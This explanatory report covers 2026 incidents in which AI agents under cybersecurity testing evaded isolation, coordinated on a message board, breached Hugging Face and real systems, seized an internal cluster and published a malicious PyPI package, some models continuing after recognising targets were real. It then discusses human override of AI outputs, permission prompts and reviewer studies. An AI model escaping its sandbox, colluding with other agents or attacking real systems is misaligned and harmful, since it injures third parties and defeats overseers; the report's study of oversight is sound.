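In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The tasks came from ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to customers' versions. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions and exchanged messages on an improvised board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their tasks. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board.

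OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them. Its technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), together give this sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
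- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought that service down, OpenAI's monitoring raised a second alert, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- On 19 July, a third alert led to the investigation that uncovered the attack.

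A member of staff therefore noticed the misconduct nearly eight weeks before OpenAI stopped it, and an automated monitor detected it two weeks before the breach. OpenAI states that the leaders who handled the response in early July did not know about the message board or did not see its significance, although responders had identified the board on 27 June. All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend. The report does not discuss whether the timing affected who was available to make decisions.

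Hugging Face, an outside company, was the first to discover the breach itself. The language model it uses to sort security alerts connected the signals that revealed the intrusion. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that it had closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

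OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

Containment took longer than the announcement suggests. The monitor raised its alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Between those times, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked the test completely and cut the research environment's connections to the internet. It reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July. It stopped training and using the main model on 25 July. Staff then found another version still running and shut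 it down on 29 July.

OpenAI gives several causes, one of which is that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Another cause is that the software OpenAI uses to monitor models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors during the investigation using what it learned about this incident. More detection alone would also not have been enough, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

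Under a new rule, OpenAI expects responders who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would have required staff on 27 June to justify continuing the run rather than stopping it. If it had covered the 19 July alert, the runs would have stopped by about 12:35, before the agents took over the cluster. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

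The rule still depends on someone rating the alert as severe. OpenAI says it will define which behaviour requires escalation, and who may stop a system, isolate it or approve its return. An incident plan should assign these powers before deployment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company failed to act on several of the signals it had.

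### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Those systems belonged to three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

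Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the first day of the review, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July. No monitor at Anthropic or Irregular had raised an alarm either. Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring and a more thorough reading of the logs would have helped find the problem sooner.

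In one of the incidents, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's automated security systems limited the incident by removing the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. PyPI did not know that the package came from an AI test until Anthropic told it.

The models could also have stopped. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, which gave it access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5, which published the package, reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Only a newer research model stopped after deciding that its target was real, and by then it had already broken in. Systems such as AIR rely on the agent to recognise an incident and respond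 to it. These runs suggest a further weakness in that approach, which is that an agent can recognise the situation correctly and still carry on.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The best argument for this view is that nothing blocked the models from reaching the internet, and they were mostly acting on false information from Anthropic. The conduct of Opus 4.7 counts against it. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, and warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison of three models.

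### How long affected organisations waited

The delay in telling an affected organisation can be measured from when an agent gained access, which includes the time the laboratory took to notice, or from when the laboratory knew. A laboratory that noticed late but then told the organisation quickly would do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after the breach began, on the day it connected the two investigations. Anthropic gave notice three days after identifying its incidents, but at least 88 days after the earliest one. The time from breach to notice usually matters more to the victim than the time from identification to notice, because stolen credentials remain usable until someone replaces them.

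The delay was long on both measures in a case involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access reportedly took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days after the access, which is slightly less than Anthropic's longest interval. OpenAI waited between 10 and 40 days after learning of the access, depending on when in August it found out. The exact date is an obvious question for the inquiry that the case has since led to. Legal reporting deadlines generally run from awareness or from a later finding, so a laboratory that monitors poorly can meet every deadline and still leave a victim uninformed for months.

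Notice of an incident can also come in stages. OpenAI (2026) first announced the Hugging Face attack as a preliminary finding. A week later it added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. The first announcement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the alert of 27 June, which readers learned about on 26 August. An early notice is still useful because the recipient can replace its credentials at once, but it is weak evidence of how well the sender responded.

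### Pauses and restarts

When a laboratory does not know why a model misbehaved, the safest way to contain the problem is to stop training or testing, but it is difficult to decide when to resume. In early July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after it opened the incident. Responders had blocked the route they knew about, and the agents found another within a day. The responders had tested the repair as engineers would for an ordinary security fault, where the attacker is outside and may not return, but OpenAI was itself restarting the same kind of agent on the same impossible tasks.

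OpenAI was more cautious after the breach. It paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. According to the company's September post *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks and the large run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research. The abilities of its forthcoming Astra model gave it another reason to tighten its controls, so the incident may not fully explain the pause.

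Other projects resumed as each met new requirements for isolation and monitoring. A staged return to service also suits a benefits system, but here the danger arises before any customer uses the model.

Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a halt to external cybersecurity tests and a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes the pause more broadly, as a temporary halt in AI training.

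At both companies, the people who decided on the restart worked for the organisation that was losing time and money. OpenAI did put its remedial work through its internal Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders, and through a safety committee of its foundation's board. Neither company says it needed an outsider's consent.

### What outside reviewers examined

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the agents' conduct. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They state that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

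The outside reviewers' 91-page analysis is much longer than OpenAI's 37-page report, but its subject is narrower. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the observation in late May, the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, and the five and a half hours on 19 July. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides almost no evidence of how OpenAI's staff responded. For the staff's response, the public has OpenAI's own account, which is frank about several failures, and a promise of further internal review.

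According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. When Anthropic published its account in July, it was discussing an outside review with METR and intended the review to include access to all the transcripts.

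### Appeals against account bans

Laboratories also use automated filters to block requests that look dangerous, and they may close the accounts of users who seem to be breaking their rules. These measures sometimes stop the wrong person. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked its requests because the records it submitted were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

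OpenAI and Anthropic both let people appeal account bans through an online form. Anthropic has also published periodic totals of account bans, appeals and reversals. These totals are useful, but they don't show how many people were wrongly banned and never appealed. A banned user also needs to know which rule the company thinks they broke, how soon it will answer an appeal and whether someone new will review the evidence, none of which the totals show.

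Hugging Face needed an answer while it was still investigating, so even a good appeal process would have been too slow. It advises other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which supports security teams in using OpenAI's models for defence. Approval in advance can prevent a wrongful refusal during an incident, but only for organisations that a laboratory already knows and trusts.

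## What it means to override an AI system's output

When the providers' filters blocked requests from Hugging Face's investigators, the investigators needed someone at one of the providers to look at a single request, recognise that it came from the victim of an attack, and let it through. That would have been an override, because an authorised employee would have reversed one output and left the filter on for everyone else.

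### Where an override begins and ends

An override changes one output. Switching off an automated income check affects every later claim, so it is containment. An override also requires the authority to change the output. A caseworker who thinks a refusal is wrong but can only email her manager has flagged it. If the manager then changes the refusal, the manager has overridden it. If the caseworker reads the claimant's payslips and agrees with the software, she has approved the refusal, however carefully she checked.

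Staff can override an AI system's output on their own initiative, but an appeal has to be started by the person affected. If a system refuses a cleaner's claim, a caseworker can override the refusal or an official can reverse it on appeal, and the effect on her claim is the same. But the official must give her an answer even if the refusal stands, while a caseworker who reviews the refusal and doesn't change it usually owes nobody an explanation.

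Edits are harder to classify, but a workable test is whether the edit changes what happens to someone. If the software drafts a letter, a caseworker overrides the software when she changes the weekly award from 40 to 90, but not when she only corrects the spelling.

Some overrides leave little trace. Suppose the caseworker corrects the cleaner's monthly income from 12,000 to 1,000 and reruns the claim, and the software approves it. She has overridden the first output, but the log may show two ordinary decisions, and an agency that counts only clicks on an "override" button will miss it.

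### Before or after the output takes effect

A caseworker who overrides a refusal before the letter goes out spares the claimant any harm except the delay. If she reverses it a week later, the claimant may already have borrowed money for the rent.

Some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene first, but a person can still override their output by reversing it afterwards. For example, a bank's fraud filter may decline a card payment within milliseconds. An employee who takes the customer's call and clears the payment for a second attempt has overridden that output. Setting the filter's threshold is not an override, even though it influences thousands of outputs.

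People cannot override an action that is both fast and irreversible. If an agent emails a client's file to the wrong address, the email is gone before anyone can object, and nobody can undo the disclosure. The organisation has to add a delay, as banks do when they hold a large transfer for checks, or prevent the agent from sending files.

Reviewing every output in advance is expensive. At 2,000 decisions a day and 20 minutes each, the benefits agency would need 83 people working eight-hour days. If 20% of decisions are refusals, checking only those would take 17 people, but nobody would see the wrong approvals. The agency could instead check cases where the software's confidence is low. That would probably have missed the error in the cleaner's case, because an income twelve times too high makes a refusal look clear-cut.

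When people review only some of a system's outputs, the override rate depends on whether it is calculated from the reviewed outputs or from all of them. If a system makes 2,000 decisions in a day and caseworkers review 400 refusals and override 40, they have overridden 10% of the outputs they reviewed but 2% of the day's decisions.

### What a reviewer needs

An organisation may give reviewers the power to override in its written policy and still make it impractical to use. To set outputs aside when she should, a caseworker needs:

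- authority to change the outcome herself, within limits she knows
- time to read the case as well as the output
- information the software lacked or may have misread, such as the payslips
- a control that works, so that the payment system follows her decision
- a place to record her reason, so that engineers can look for the fault and a colleague can check her judgment
- protection from penalty, including missed targets and blame for an approval that later turns out to be wrong.

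Reviewers' need for information is easy to overlook. If a caseworker's screen shows only "monthly income 12,000, over the limit", she can confirm that 12,000 is over the limit but can't discover that the figure is wrong.

The Federal Reserve, which supervises US banks, wrote in 2011 that "effective challenge" of a model depends on the incentives, competence and influence of the experts who examine it as a whole. Time and a usable control matter more to a caseworker, who has to challenge individual outputs all day.

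### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office, which runs immigration enforcement, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what action officials should consider next in a case. IPIC applies written rules and is not a trained model. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation, and a rejection is an override.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about the tool. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations. It later described such features as "design nudges" in a complaint, according to Computer Weekly.

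The UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled on a dispute over the release of those documents in its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). The Home Office told the regulator that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because someone still has to enter it in the main casework system. The regulator accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold information, not whether officials review recommendations properly.

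Officials seem to have the authority to override, but they may lack the time or be penalized for doing so. Suppose an official handles 70 recommendations a day at six minutes each, and each rejection requires a written explanation that takes another four minutes. Rejecting 15 of them adds an hour, enough time for ten more cases. An official with a backlog would notice that, even without a target for acceptances. The extra step before an action takes effect gives the official another chance to reconsider, though someone who has just accepted a recommendation may copy it over without reconsidering.

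Asking officials why they rejected a recommendation is sensible, since engineers can learn little from an unexplained rejection. But asking only about rejections makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. If the Home Office also required a reason for every acceptance, officials would soon paste in a stock phrase. Asking about a random sample of acceptances would probably produce better answers.

### Approving an agent's every step

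Users of coding agents can face many such decisions in an afternoon. Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command, and a user who refuses has overridden the action before it happens. She has the authority and the means to refuse, but she may not have the time to consider every request. Spending 30 seconds on each of 200 prompts would take an hour and 40 minutes.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because a plan is easier to compare with what they wanted. They may also have changed their minds, so the difference doesn't prove that reviewing plans catches more errors. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

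Since most commands are harmless, a 97% approval rate could be about right. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943.

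The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like fatigue, though part of it may be because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. The company doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the same experiment. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when working with their own code, they would still miss more than half.

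The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same default for most Claude apps. When the classifier in auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. A user who then approves the action overrides the classifier, not the agent. Approval isn't enough for a few categories of action, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Manual approval returns if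 Claude can't make progress after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users can also interrupt an agent without waiting for an approval prompt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often. This may be a better use of their attention than approving each step, but it only works while they are watching.

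### The rules in Europe and in US banking

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. The Act lists these as separate powers, so a stop button alone does not provide all of them.

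The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. All these abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not require anyone to review each output, except for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. In that case, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Some police, border and asylum work is exempt from this rule.

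Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough time. Neither article expressly requires a recorded reason for an override or protects the reviewer from penalty. An agency could therefore buy software with a well-designed override button and still set targets that discourage caseworkers from using it.

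Both articles are among the postponed obligations, so neither will apply before 2 December 2027.

US bank supervisors treated overrides as evidence about the model. Their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, covered cases where expert users had "ignored, altered, or reversed" a model's output. In the text adopted by the FDIC (2024), the US deposit insurer, such overrides indicate that the model has limitations or is not performing as intended in some respect. Banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track their results. If the override rate was high or overrides consistently improved results, the model often needed revision or redevelopment.

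The three federal banking agencies rescinded that guidance on 17 April 2026, as FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), has no passage on overrides but refers to "overlays" and adjustments, which typically correct a model's outputs as a group, for example by adding 10% to every predicted loss.

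The new text is also narrower and less strict. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They exclude simple rule-based software, as well as generative and agentic AI, which they consider too new and fast-changing. Banks still have good reasons to track overrides. One is fair lending law, since loan officers who make exceptions for some applicants may discriminate against others. The old reasoning about frequent overrides also still holds, but only if the people who override are usually right.

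### When overrides make decisions more accurate

For a yes-or-no decision, an override turns one answer into the other. If the software was wrong, the override corrects it. If the software was right, the override introduces an error. Let r be the share of all decisions that reviewers override, and p the share of those overrides that are right. Correct overrides raise accuracy by rp, and mistaken ones lower it by r(1 − p), so:

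Change in accuracy = rp − r(1 − p) = r(2p − 1)

The result is positive only if p is above one half. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 9,000 right. Reviewers override 600 of them, 240 rightly and 360 wrongly. That leaves 9,000 + 240 − 360 = 8,880 right decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.8%. The formula gives the same drop of 1.2 percentage points, since r is 0.06, p is 0.4 and 0.06 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.012.

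These reviewers did better than chance, since only about 10% of random overrides would have been right. They overrode 24% of the system's errors and only 4% of its correct decisions. But the system made nine times as many correct decisions as errors, so most of their overrides were still wrong.

If an AI system is wrong in a share e of cases and reviewers catch a share s of its errors, they improve accuracy only if they override less than s × e / (1 − e) of its correct decisions. This limit falls as the system becomes more accurate, so reviewers need to be more careful or override less often. For reviewers who catch 60% of errors, the limit is about 6.7% of correct decisions when the system is 90% right, but only about 0.6% when it is 99% right.

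The formula weights both kinds of error equally, though people rarely see them as equally bad. Suppose the agency decides that a wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong payment. The table applies this weighting to the same 600 overrides, with the harm of one wrong payment as the unit.

| What the 600 overrides do | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | Effect on total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
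| Turn refusals into approvals | 240 fewer | 360 more | Falls by 600 |
| Turn approvals into refusals | 360 more | 240 fewer | Rises by 1,200 |

Accuracy falls by 1.2 percentage points in both rows, yet the overrides in the first row do more good than harm. If a correct override prevents harm a and a mistaken one causes harm b, overriding reduces harm when p is greater than b / (a + b). Here the threshold is 20% for overriding a refusal and 80% for overriding an approval. Someone has to choose the four-to-one ratio between the harm of a wrongful refusal and that of a wrongful approval, and the cleaner might choose a higher ratio than the agency's finance director.

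If there are more than two possible answers, an override can replace one wrong answer with another. If a caseworker changes an award from 40 to 70 when the right figure is 90, the error falls from 50 to 20, but the award is still wrong. In such cases, an agency could measure the average error in money.

Estimating p may also be difficult. A lender can judge an overridden rejection by whether the applicant repays, but it can't judge an overridden approval this way because the applicant doesn't get the loan. The benefits agency can estimate p more easily because someone can check the payslips afterwards.

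### What an override rate can show

The same override rate can come from good or bad review. The table shows four invented offices that use different software. Its last column is calculated from the formula.

| Office | System accuracy | Override rate | Share of overrides that are right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1% | 90% | 99.8% |
| B | 90% | 1% | 90% | 90.8% |
| C | 75% | 20% | 90% | 91% |
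| D | 95% | 20% | 20% | 83% |

The same override rate can reflect different situations. Offices A and B both override 1% of outputs, but reviewers in A catch nine in ten of the system's errors, while those in B catch fewer than one in ten. Offices C and D both override 20%. In C, the reviewers are correcting the errors of a poor system, and SR 11-7 would have called for the bank to revisit its model. In D, the model is fairly good and the reviewers are making the results worse, so redeveloping the model would be the wrong response.

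To tell these offices apart, a manager needs to know whether individual decisions were right. She could ask experienced caseworkers to decide a random sample of overridden and accepted cases again, without seeing what the software or the first reviewer concluded. The overridden cases would give an estimate of p, and the accepted ones would show how many errors reviewers miss. Planting known errors, as Anthropic did, takes less work and also shows how many errors reviewers miss, if the planted errors resemble real ones.

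The FDIC text warns that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and advises banks to consider the motives behind users' objections. A loan officer paid per loan has more reason to dispute a rejection than an approval. Caseworkers in a benefits office under pressure to save money might query generous awards and let refusals through. The office would see this only if it counted overrides of approvals and refusals separately.

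## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

When both kinds of mistake do equal harm, a benefits agency gains from its caseworkers' overrides only if more than half of them are right. An agency that relies on human review without testing it assumes that they are, and this assumption is common. The EU's data protection supervisor notes that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against the risks of automated decisions (EDPS, 2025).

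The case for human adjudication depends on four premises:

1. Reviewers know something that the system does not.
2. They can tell its errors from its correct outputs.
3. They have the time and freedom to disagree.
4. Their corrections do not add worse errors or bias.

All four conditions have to hold at once. For example, a caseworker who has the cleaner's payslips but only two minutes per file may not read them.

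### What reviewers know

Reviewers often have, or can get, evidence that the software never received. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, studied sellers' appeals at a large online marketplace, where a second reviewer re-examines appeals that a first reviewer has rejected. They counted an average of 4.9 investigative steps, such as contacting a supplier, in successful appeals and 2.0 in the others. They argue that second reviewers often reversed a rejection because they had checked something new, not because they reasoned better about the same documents. The direction of causation is uncertain, though, since a reviewer may also check more when an appeal already looks promising.

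The best evidence that such knowledge can correct a faulty output comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to estimate how likely the children are to be removed from home or reported again. It displays a score from 1 to 20 and marks the report for "mandatory" investigation if the removal score is 18 or more. A worker then needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. After the launch, a fault in the database queries replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

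De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. Their data covered January 2015 to December 2017. They excluded reports that the county was legally required to investigate and families already under investigation, which left 27,575 records from 11,802 reports.

The workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Among reports whose correct score merited the mandatory mark, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. They sent 66% of all the reports the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

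They were better at noticing risk that the tool had understated. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated in that range, the county then accepted for services more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers may not have realised that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the original records, so they could reach a sound judgment without the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access helped, as did the workers' experience from before the tool existed. Staff who have only ever worked with a score may do less well.

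The result is encouraging, but workers still investigated more than half of the families that the tool had marked by mistake. Most of the displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so some of these families were probably near the threshold anyway. The researchers also count a score as wrong if it differs from the one a working model would have produced, but the working model's score may itself have been a poor forecast.

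### Telling errors from correct outputs

Bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm used each defendant's age, criminal history and current charges to recommend release or detention before trial. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, the same outcomes the algorithm predicts. The judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

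It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A simple comparison would also confuse accuracy with strictness, since a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct. Angelova and colleagues dealt with both problems in four steps:

1. They relied on the nearly random assignment of cases, which gave judges working the same shifts similar mixes of defendants.
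2. For defendants at or below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They extended the line to a release rate of 100%, which estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone in the group went free.
3. They repeated this for a range of scores to find the misconduct rate that the algorithm alone would produce at each release rate.
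4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. Roughly 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in demographics, politics and experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants, so the difference seems to come from how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

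The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges' rate stayed near its usual level.

These judges had less information than the call workers. They generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. Their task was also harder, because they had to forecast whether someone would come to court, which statistical models tend to do better than people. A call worker can look up whether a family has a history with the county. The cleaner's case is closer to the call workers' task, because a reviewer can answer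 the question by checking her payslips.

Other studies that Angelova and colleagues cite also give mixed results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm made worse hires. Agarwal and colleagues found that an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' decisions on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

Reviewers can make two opposite errors. They show automation bias when they accept too much, as most of the Claude Code testers did in approving a dangerous command. They show algorithm aversion when they distrust a system after seeing it make a mistake, and reject advice that is better than their own judgment. An agency that tells its caseworkers to be more sceptical may therefore lead them to reject good advice instead of accepting bad advice. Complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse,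 while making people accountable for their decisions reduces it, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review.

### Time and freedom to disagree

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County shows how much reviewers can miss when they are short of time. It handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the creditor wins because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each request, checking about 55 pages of documents against more than a dozen legal requirements.

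*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before it was granted. In one random sample of more than 90 requests, six had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court had rejected no requests on these grounds.

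The auditors took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, 30,000 requests would take 7,050 hours a year instead of 2,000. The extra time may not explain the whole difference, because the auditors also worked from detailed guidelines. Although creditors rather than a computer made the mistakes, a caseworker with a long queue of automated refusals is in much the same position as the court's attorneys.

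How freely a reviewer can disagree with an algorithm depends partly on who takes the blame for mistakes. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released person reoffends, the judge can presumably shift some of the blame to an algorithm that recommended release, but not to one that recommended detention.

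Public pressure has a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain just before the vote, but soon went back to their usual behaviour. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra compliance apparently made little difference to safety.

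Reviewers sometimes overrule a system even when doing so takes an extra step. In Allegheny County, workers declined to investigate about a third of the reports that the system had marked for mandatory investigation, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. By contrast, clerks using Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people reportedly changed its classifications very rarely. They may have lacked time or feared having to justify a change, but the profiles may also have been mostly right.

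### New errors and new bias

Reviewers may also fail to correct a system's discrimination, or add their own. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system and some without. One version of the system was designed to be fair, and another was generic and discriminated.

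The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic and fair versions, so their oversight did not prevent the generic version's discrimination. The fair version reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. In its account of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The European Commission wanted to know whether to restrict people who misuse AI or help those who mean well. In this experiment, correcting the system achieved more than relying on its overseers, at least for gender. The participants were professionals, which makes the result more persuasive than one from students. But an experiment cannot reproduce all the checks an employer or a bank applies to its staff's decisions.

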